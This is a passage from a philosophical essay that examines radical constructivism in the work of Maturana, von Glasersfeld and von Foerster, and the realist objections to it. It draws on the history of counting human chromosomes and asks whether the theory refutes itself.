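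Peters, who taught at the same university, answered with Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8, but after 1,000 continues with 1,004 and 1,008. No finite set of examples rules this out, because any such set fits many rules. On the interpretation Peters adopts, the pupil is wrong because people who share the practice of adding two find it natural to go on differently. A constructivist can then explain correction without supposing that the world imposes a structure on language.

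This is a reasonable account of misusing a word or a rule, but it does not work for mistakes about facts, as the history of counting human chromosomes shows. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and biologists repeated that number for the next three decades. At the end of 1955, Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan in Sweden used a better method of spreading the chromosomes out and counted 46. They mentioned in their paper that some colleagues had earlier broken off a study of human liver cells because they repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes and could not find all 48.

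The practice of biologists settled what to call a chromosome, and for thirty years it also produced agreement that the number was 48. Those who said 48 were going on in the way that biologists found natural, but they were wrong. Wittgenstein himself distinguished agreement in the language people use from agreement in their opinions, and Peters's answer to Nola works only if the two are the same. The liver study strongly supports the process claim, because the researchers' expectations nearly made them discard a correct result. But those expectations did not change the number of chromosomes on the slides.

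Peters also argued that Nola's objectivism was itself a construction, because Nola had used distinctions learned from a philosophical tradition to build an interpretation that nobody could get directly from reality. This is true of Nola, and equally of Tjio and Levan, whose count depended on years of training. This means that people have to work to arrive at their views, which realists accept. Peters did not pursue the argument. He agreed with several of Nola's criticisms and said he would not try to defend constructivism.

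McCarthy and Sears (2000), in *Science Education*, suggest why it is so tempting to conclude that we cannot know an independent world because we construct our knowledge. They think that by "knowledge" von Glasersfeld usually means what other people call belief. If a reader replaces "knowledge" with "belief" throughout his work, most of its paradoxes disappear and a sensible account of how people form beliefs remains. People make their beliefs, but they have to discover whether these are true. Biologists believed that human cells had 48 chromosomes and later that they had 46, but this change in belief made no difference to the cells.

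McCarthy and Sears are right that viability is no substitute for truth. The false belief that humans have 48 chromosomes served biologists well enough for thirty years. But McCarthy and Sears go too far when they add that every belief is viable as long as somebody holds it. A gambler can keep his faith in a system that loses money every week, and von Glasersfeld would not call that system viable.

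Von Glasersfeld gave up the concept of truth because nobody can check whether a claim is true except by checking the evidence for it. Constructivists also suspect that the word is used to silence people. Gadenne answers that for a realist, "it is true that A" is exactly as well supported as "A", so saying "and that's the truth" adds no evidence. But we still need the word, or an equivalent, to say that the evidence in 1930 favoured 48 human chromosomes and that this number was nevertheless wrong.

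### Trying the opposite assumption

Dewey Dykstra, an American science educator, writes in *What Can We Learn from the Misunderstandings of Radical Constructivism?* (2010) that critics like these seem unable to reason from radical constructivism's central tenet, which is the opposite of the realist's. According to Riegler and Quale, he compares realism and radical constructivism to two of Kuhn's paradigms and maintains that the usual objections have meaning only for someone who is already a realist. He would like the two sides to stop trying to prove each other wrong. He thinks realists should examine their assumption that we can know a mind-independent world, and then work out what would follow from assuming the reverse.

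Some objections do depend on realism. Nola's definition of knowledge includes truth, and a constructivist who rejects the definition need not worry about its consequences. Others are plain misreadings. In *Consequences of Rejecting Constructivism* (2010), Leslie Steffe asks why realists reject the theory out of hand and protests that radical constructivists do not deny reality, which is correct about von Glasersfeld. But one need not be a realist to ask whether the limit claim follows from the process claim, or to notice that "in mind" has two meanings. The difficulty about memory arises inside von Glasersfeld's own theory, for somebody who assumes only that there are experiences.

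Dykstra's defence would also protect realists. If nobody can fairly criticise a position without first adopting its central tenet, then von Glasersfeld's complaint that realists can never show that their knowledge matches the world also fails, since many realists do not accept that knowledge requires such a demonstration.

Still, the experiment that Dykstra recommends is worth trying. If a biologist assumes from tomorrow that she cannot know a mind-independent world, she will prepare the same slides, count 46 chromosomes, and tell the same parents that their child has an extra chromosome. It is hard to find anything she would do differently. Dykstra and Steffe were both replying to the Australian philosopher Peter Slezak, who argued in *Radical Constructivism* that unclear jargon hides the fact that the theory's central claims are either implausible or banal. He also considered its advice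 to teachers common sense presented as a revolution.

Slezak's two options leave out an interpretation of Maturana's sentence "there is no object of knowledge" that is neither uncontroversial nor unbelievable. The sentence seems to support Slezak because hardly any scientist would disagree with it if it means that the brain contains no copies of things, and it is unbelievable if it means that nobody knows anything about the Moon.

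### Knowing things by what they do

In his fourth step Maturana said that a description represents only relations given in interactions. One can take this to mean that we know things by what they do to us and to one another, not by what they are in themselves. His pharmacologists knew the hormone by its effect on the rabbit. Physicists know electric charge in the same way. They can state very precisely how charged bodies attract, repel and respond to magnets, but they have nothing to say about what charge is in itself. The philosopher Rae Langton argued in *Kantian Humility* (1998) that Kant meant this when he said that we cannot know things in themselves, and David Lewis later defended a similar view without relying on Kant.

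This version of the limit claim survives the realists' objections. It may still be false, because there may be nothing more to electric charge than what it does, in which case physicists are not missing anything. But if there is something more, no experiment could reveal it, since experiments can only detect what things do.

It gives constructivists much less than they wanted, however. The German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who had studied under Johannes Müller, held in the 1870s that sensations are signs of things and need not resemble them. He added that the same object, acting in the same circumstances, always produces the same sign, so regularities among the signs correspond to regularities among the things. Somebody who accepts that we know things only by their effects can still learn many laws, and can find out that a planet exists or that a hormone is present.

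The English mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 that this kind of knowledge is limited. Russell had suggested that we know only the structure of the physical world and not which relations hold in it, and Newman objected that this would amount to almost nothing. If somebody says that the objects in a locked trunk stand in *some* relation that puts them in a row, we learn at most how many objects there are, because any collection can be put in a row by some relation. To say something substantial, he has to name the relation, for example that each object is heavier than the next.

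So the realist must claim to know more than a bare pattern. She must know that one thing causes another, or happens before it. Von Glasersfeld could reply that causation is one of our own concepts, as Kant had taught. But he needed the concept himself when he said that the real world constrains us. Friedrich Jacobi made a similar complaint about Kant in 1787, writing that he could not enter Kant's system without assuming that things in themselves affect us, and could not stay in it with that assumption.

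## Does the theory refute itself?

Jacobi's complaint about Kant also fits Maturana. Readers enter Maturana's theory through facts about frogs, pigeons and nerve cells, and learn at the end that nobody can know such facts as they are apart from an observer. Critics have often said that such a theory refutes itself, but they have meant two different things by this.

One charge is that if all truth is relative to an observer, so is the truth of this theory, and a realist seems free to ignore it. The other is that Maturana undermines his own evidence when he argues from biology that biology gives us no knowledge of an independent world. He seems to be in the position of a juror who decides that nothing a certain witness says is reliable because the witness said so himself. The witness may well be unreliable, but the juror can't have learned it from his testimony.

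### Relative truth

In the postscript to his 1970 report, reprinted in his book with Varela, Maturana wrote that "all truth and falsehood in the cultural domain are necessarily relative". He argued from biology that a living system's only final standard is whether its interactions help to maintain it, and that no standard is absolute because each system refers only to itself.

Plato brought the charge about content against Protagoras, who taught that each person is the measure of what is true. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates points out that most people think Protagoras is wrong. By Protagoras' own teaching, their opinion is true, so he has to admit that his teaching is false. Protagoras can reply that it is false only *for them* and still true for him. But then he has told them something about himself and given them no reason to change their minds.

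Maturana could try to improve on Protagoras by arguing that the principle that truth is relative holds within every frame of reference, much as the speed of light is the same in every frame in Einstein's special theory of relativity. The speed of a train depends on who measures it, but everyone who measures the speed of light in empty space gets the same result. This position would be consistent, but realists deny the principle, so it doesn't hold within their frame as it stands. Maturana would have to show that their own beliefs commit them to it.

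He was not hopeful about doing so. The same postscript states that "no one can ever be rationally convinced of a truth" that they did not already hold implicitly among their ultimate beliefs. The charge about content therefore doesn't show that Maturana contradicts himself, provided that he applies his relativism to itself. He still has to explain why anyone else should accept his relativism.

### "Only electromagnetic waves"

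The charge about evidence is more serious, and a remark in von Foerster's 1973 lecture shows why. After explaining that nerve cells signal "how much" but not "what", von Foerster said that "out there" there is no light and no colour, and that "there are only electromagnetic waves". He added that there is no sound or music, only variations in air pressure, no heat or cold, only molecules moving faster or slower, and certainly no pain.

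Many realists would agree with all of this. Galileo wrote in 1623 that tastes, smells and colours would vanish if there were no living creatures, while shapes and motions would remain. But von Foerster had to rely on physicists' discoveries to say that there are waves out there. In the 1850s Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured the charge in a jar by its electrical force and again by its magnetic effect when discharged. From their result, James Clerk Maxwell calculated in the early 1860s that electromagnetic disturbances should travel at about 310,700 kilometres a second. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light with a spinning toothed wheel in 1849 and found about 314,900. Maxwell concluded from the close agreement that light is an electromagnetic disturbance. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz produced such waves with sparks and detected them across a room, though no human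 sense responds to them.

If physicists learned in this way what is out there, then people can know something about an independent world, and the limit claim is false. If the waves are instead as much our invention as the colours, then von Foerster's "only" is unjustified, because he has replaced one invention with another and given no reason to think that either is closer to what is out there.

Since he puts "out there" in quotation marks, he may have meant only that physicists don't use colour words when they describe light. That is true, but it is a fact about how physicists talk and doesn't make the environment our invention.

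His principle about nerve cells raises the same difficulty. To discover that a cell in the eye and a cell in the skin send the same kind of impulse, physiologists had to know that light had fallen on one and that something had pressed on the other. Maturana's account of perturbation also requires somebody to know that an outside event occurred. In his introduction to the 1980 book, Maturana said he had always regretted giving in to friends who wanted him to use causal language about the circular organisation of living systems. He held that causality belongs to an observer's descriptions and does not operate in the things described. If that applies to triggering as well, light triggers changes in a retina only in somebody's description, and the argument for a closed nervous system loses its premise.

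The German neurobiologist Gerhard Roth tried to make the position consistent in *Das Gehirn und seine Wirklichkeit* (1994). If the brain constructs everything a person perceives, it also constructs the head she sees in the mirror. But the brain is inside the head, so it seems to be inside one of its own constructions. Roth's solution was to distinguish two brains. The real brain belongs to a world independent of consciousness, which he called *Realität*, and produces the world of experience, or *Wirklichkeit*. The brain that surgeons and physiologists see belongs to the world of experience, so it is one of the things the real brain constructs.

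This removes the puzzle but doesn't answer the objection about evidence. Roth's evidence that brains construct experience came from electrodes and microscopes, so it concerns the brain as it appears. If his findings also hold for the real brain, he knows something about a thing independent of experience. If they don't, he has no reason to call whatever produces experience a brain. He could say that only relations carry over, so that differences among visible brains correspond to differences among real ones. That is plausible, but it means we know real brains through their effects, which is the kind of knowledge Helmholtz described.

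The puzzle also has a simpler solution. When a surgeon looks at a patient's brain, her seeing happens in her own head, and the brain she sees is in the patient's. If she looks at a scan of her own brain, the picture is on the screen, so nothing has to be inside itself in either case.

### Descriptions of what lies beyond description

In their preface to the 1980 book, the series editors Robert Cohen and Marx Wartofsky called its standpoint "almost paradoxical" because it describes living systems in terms of what lies outside the domain of descriptions. Maturana and Varela treat a living system as a unity that refers only to itself and, from its own point of view, has no outside, yet anyone who describes it as a unity does so from outside it.

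Maturana's distinction between an organism and its observer answers this objection. A biographer can describe the outside world that a hermit knows nothing about without making the hermit any less isolated. The paradox returns only when Maturana turns from the organism to the observer. In the introduction he wrote that, metaphorically speaking, matter is the creation of the spirit (the observer in language), and the spirit is the creation of the matter it creates. He added, "This is not a paradox". The circle he describes resembles M. C. Escher's print of two hands drawing each other, which is possible only because Escher drew both.

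Danilo Zolo, an Italian political philosopher, found a sharper inconsistency in the theory in his article *Autopoiesis* (Telos, 1990). Wolfe sets out Zolo's critique in *Critical Environments* and tries to answer it. On Zolo's reading, Maturana and Varela want to keep a tie to empirical science. They insist that they rely on no forces "not found in the physical universe" and that autopoietic unity is more than a useful descriptive concept. Yet they also hold that a scientific explanation only reformulates a phenomenon, and that observers project a system onto the space of their own manipulations and then describe the projection.

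To connect the two positions, Maturana and Varela maintain that the logic of a description is "necessarily isomorphic" with the logic of the substratum in which the describing takes place. Two things are isomorphic if the parts and relations of one correspond to those of the other, as the notes on a page correspond to the notes a pianist plays. Zolo objected that Maturana and Varela had themselves argued that nothing can be said about the substratum, so they could not say that it shared its form with anything.

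Wolfe thinks Zolo relied too loosely on the opposition between objective and subjective. Maturana had written that science does without an independent reality but does not become subjective, since the opposition makes sense only where someone could point to such a reality. Wolfe adds that once an observer has specified a system, she can't describe its workings however she likes. Someone who decides to treat a cell as a self-producing network has to accept whatever its chemistry turns out to be.

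That is true, and it answers anyone who thinks Maturana's science would be arbitrary. But it doesn't answer Zolo's objection, because Maturana and Varela were comparing a description with what lies beyond all description. If they dropped the claim of isomorphism, they would have no explanation of why predictions succeed, but if they keep it, they know quite a lot about the form of an independent world, because most of what physicists know can be stated as relations.

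Blanco found a related problem in the idea that we make reality. Realists and constructivists, he argues, have defined themselves against each other. Realists hold that we can know a substantial reality, and therefore that one exists, while constructivists hold that we construct all reality, and therefore that there is no other. But the statement that we make reality is itself a causal claim about what exists and how it comes about. Alongside Maturana's theory of knowledge, Blanco finds a general theory of what living systems are and a theory of what mind is. He concludes that biological constructivists inherited the unexamined commitments of the sceptics, solipsists and pragmatists they thought they had left behind.

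His criticism applies more to Maturana than to von Glasersfeld, who tried to make no claims about what exists. It also doesn't count against the biology. Blanco likes the biology's emphasis on whole organisms and relations, and describes the approach as realist in its own way.

### Accepting the circle

Maturana expected some of these objections. Early in the 1970 report, he wrote that what he says at any moment rests on the validity of the whole theory, which explains why he can say it. He left "cognition", "life" and "interaction" undefined, trusting that the theory's internal consistency would show he was using the words properly. At the end he claimed that he had explained how a circular living system can give rise to an observer, and that this result "proves the validity of this analysis".

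Maturana was right that a theory of knowledge ought to account for the person who wrote it, but doing so doesn't make a theory valid. A novelist can write a consistent novel about a woman writing that same novel, and the book will account for its own existence without being true.

Realists also reason in a circle. People used their eyes to find out that animals evolved, and evolution helps to explain why eyes are fairly reliable. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson joked that a monkey without a realistic perception of the branch it jumped for was soon a dead monkey. This circle doesn't prove realism, since someone who distrusted her eyes would also distrust the fossils she saw with them. But the realist's conclusion that eyes are fairly reliable gives some support to the observations she started with, whereas Maturana's conclusion weakens the support for his.

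Maturana also went too far in writing that each part of his theory "appear[s] justified only in the perspective of the whole". The frog recordings appeared in 1959, when he still assumed an independent reality, and people who reject everything he wrote later can accept them. McMullin found the missing rule in the model cell by examining its source code, without first having to decide whether the whole theory was right.

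Scheper and Scheper (1996), in *Autopsies on Autopoiesis*, made the opposite complaint, that nobody can test the theory. They called its central concept tautological and argued that nobody can determine what in the world corresponds to the theory's terms, because Maturana and Varela never specified the organisation of an autopoietic system. This is too sweeping, since chemists and programmers have checked particular systems against the definition. But to the extent that the complaint is right, it weakens Maturana's reply, because internal consistency would then be his theory's only support.

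### A theory in parentheses

By 1988 Maturana answered differently, by applying objectivity in parentheses to his own theory. In a passage from "Ontology of Observing" that Shkliarevsky (2007) quotes in *The Paradox of Observing, Autopoiesis, and The Future of Social Sciences*, he explained that he would go on talking about objects because we have no other language, but would not claim that an independent reality made his statements valid.

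This fully answers the charge about content. It also partly answers the one about evidence, because Maturana can say that frogs and neurons belong to the experience of scientists who share certain ways of testing explanations. He makes no claims about anything beyond that experience.

This leaves Maturana with no argument against a realist. He can invite her to put parentheses around her objects, but she can decline. In 1970 he had already described a person's ultimate premises as a choice that expresses a preference, and proposed "aesthetic seduction" in place of reason as the source of a universal system of values. Seduction may lead a realist to adopt constructivism because she finds it more attractive, but it would not show her that she was mistaken.

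Maturana's claims were not always so modest. He maintained that people who take their ability to know for granted overlook their own biology. This criticism is valid only if the biology also holds for them, whichever path they prefer.

Von Glasersfeld gave a similar reply but had less to retract. At the end of his 1984 introduction, he warned readers not to take radical constructivism as a picture of an absolute reality. He offered it as a possible model of how organisms come to know, to be judged, like any other idea, by whether it is viable. Because he claimed only that the theory was useful, he did not contradict himself by denying that it pictured an absolute reality.

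But usefulness gives little reason to prefer constructivism to realism. Constructivism may help a teacher, but a biologist who believes she is counting real chromosomes works perfectly well without it, so she has no practical reason to give up her realism.

Von Glasersfeld also made a stronger claim, that a match between knowledge and reality can *never* be demonstrated, and he thought realists had to answer it whether or not they found it useful. A reader may decline a model, but she has to accept a proof or find the mistake in it. If his argument is a proof, his theory is not merely one option among others, but if the argument is part of the model, realists may ignore it.

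### Using science against science

A more aggressive reply is that the constructivist doesn't have to believe that the frogs are real. He can accept the realist's science for the sake of argument and show that it leads to the conclusion that such science is impossible, which is then the realist's problem. This is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that assumes something in order to show that it cannot be true. On this reading, von Foerster can use the physics of electromagnetic waves in his argument without having to believe it.

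In 1940 Bertrand Russell used an argument of this form against naive realism, the view that things are just as they look. Naive realists arrive at physics by trusting their senses, but according to physics, things are not as they look. So if naive realism is true, it is false, and therefore it is false.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought sceptics were entitled to such arguments. In "The Nature of Natural Knowledge" (1975) he pointed out that "sceptical doubts are scientific doubts". People began to distrust their senses because of illusions such as sticks that look bent in water, and they could recognise an illusion only by trusting other perceptions, as Ryle's false coins illustrated. Quine said that a sceptic who assumes science in order to refute it does not beg the question, because the argument, if carried out, would be a straightforward *reductio*.

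This is the best reply to the charge about evidence, and it even fits Maturana's remark about rational conviction. According to John Aubrey, Thomas Hobbes, at forty, came across Pythagoras's theorem in an open copy of Euclid and swore that it was impossible. He read the proof, then the earlier proofs it relied on, until he was convinced. Hobbes accepted something he had denied because it followed from things he already accepted. A constructivist who could show a realist that constructivism follows from what she already accepts would not need to seduce her.

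The *reductio* works against naive realism, because physics and physiology do show that a tomato's redness is not in the light in the way people unthinkingly suppose. But to refute a realist who claims only fallible knowledge, the constructivist must infer from physiology that nobody can know any physiology. That inference requires a step from the process claim to the limit claim, and physiology does not justify that step.

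Even a real contradiction would show only that at least one assumption is false, not which one. A realist who found that her beliefs about the nervous system ruled out all knowledge of nervous systems could reasonably suspect one of those beliefs instead of concluding that such knowledge is impossible. The claim that a closed network cannot tell perception from hallucination would be a good one to question first.

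A successful *reductio* would also leave the constructivist without any biology. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus accepted this kind of result, and compared his arguments to a purgative drug, which leaves the body along with whatever it expels. Unlike Sextus, Maturana had a theory of cells to lose, and he was proud of having given older philosophical intuitions what he called "an adequate biological and epistemological foundation". If the argument destroys that foundation, he can no longer claim that living systems are closed, or that to live is to know.

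Von Glasersfeld can accept this more easily, because he thought that the sceptics' arguments did not depend on biology. He would still have to stop using Darwin's theory as evidence about why ideas survive and use it only as a comparison.

### Getting outside one's own observing

Shkliarevsky, a historian, treats Maturana's difficulty as one case of a wider paradox. Anyone who claims objective knowledge must be able to examine her own observing as well as the thing she observes, but she can never step outside that observing. He finds the same problem in a dispute between the historians Perez Zagorin and Keith Jenkins. Both accept that reality exists independently of our minds and that historians construct their accounts of the past, but neither can explain how a constructed account could also belong to objective reality. Shkliarevsky notes that the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann allowed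 each position to be open to criticism from another, but he thinks this leads to an endless series of observers.

Against Maturana, he points out that systems that can adapt are not entirely closed, so they can know something about what is outside them. He adds that Maturana gives no biological explanation of why people have a notion of objectivity.

His own solution builds on Piaget's account of infancy. Nerve signals regulate a baby's reflexes, which develop through exercise into coordinated looking, listening and grasping. Early in the second year, the child begins to search for hidden objects, which shows that lasting mental images now guide the movements. Language and other symbols later stabilise the images. Each level regulates the one before it but is unstable at first, so it needs a further level to regulate it.

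Shkliarevsky argues that this whole process must have a regulator too. He identifies it as a balance between stability and instability, and calls it homeorhesis, a term from the British biologist Conrad Waddington. Since he regards regulation as a form of reflection, he concludes that an observer who takes up this position can examine every stage of the process, including her own part in it.

The argument is weakest in its step from regulation to reflection. Waddington described how a developing embryo, after a disturbance, returns to its course of development rather than to a fixed state. The embryo does this without reflecting. It is also unclear how a person would take up the position of a balance.

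An observer can correct for her own position without standing outside all observing. The woman who swapped one ball for another could tell from inside her own loop what her body was adding. Similarly, a navigator can check her compass by sailing the same line in both directions, without leaving the ship.

In *Reconstructing Maturana*, Dougall (2000) proposes a simpler solution. He traces the puzzles in Maturana's metaphysics largely to difficulties of method, and finds the clue to resolving them in how Aristotle solved the same problem. He reconstructs Maturana's claims on that basis, which he says removes the inconsistencies without materially affecting the theory of autopoiesis.

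Aristotle's distinction between what is clearer to us and what is clearer by nature helps here. At the beginning of the *Physics*, he says that inquiry proceeds from the first to the second. A biologist has to start from her own observations, and she learns about cells from them. She then learns that she is made of cells, which have to work before she can observe anything. Her knowledge of cells depends on her as an observer, and she depends on cells to exist. These are two different kinds of dependence, so matter and spirit do not have to create each other.

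Read this way, "Anything said is said by an observer" means that every inquiry begins with an observer. Maturana would keep all of his biology, and the charge about evidence would no longer apply to it, because observations of cells would count as fallible evidence about cells. But he would have to give up the claim that an entity exists only once somebody has distinguished it.
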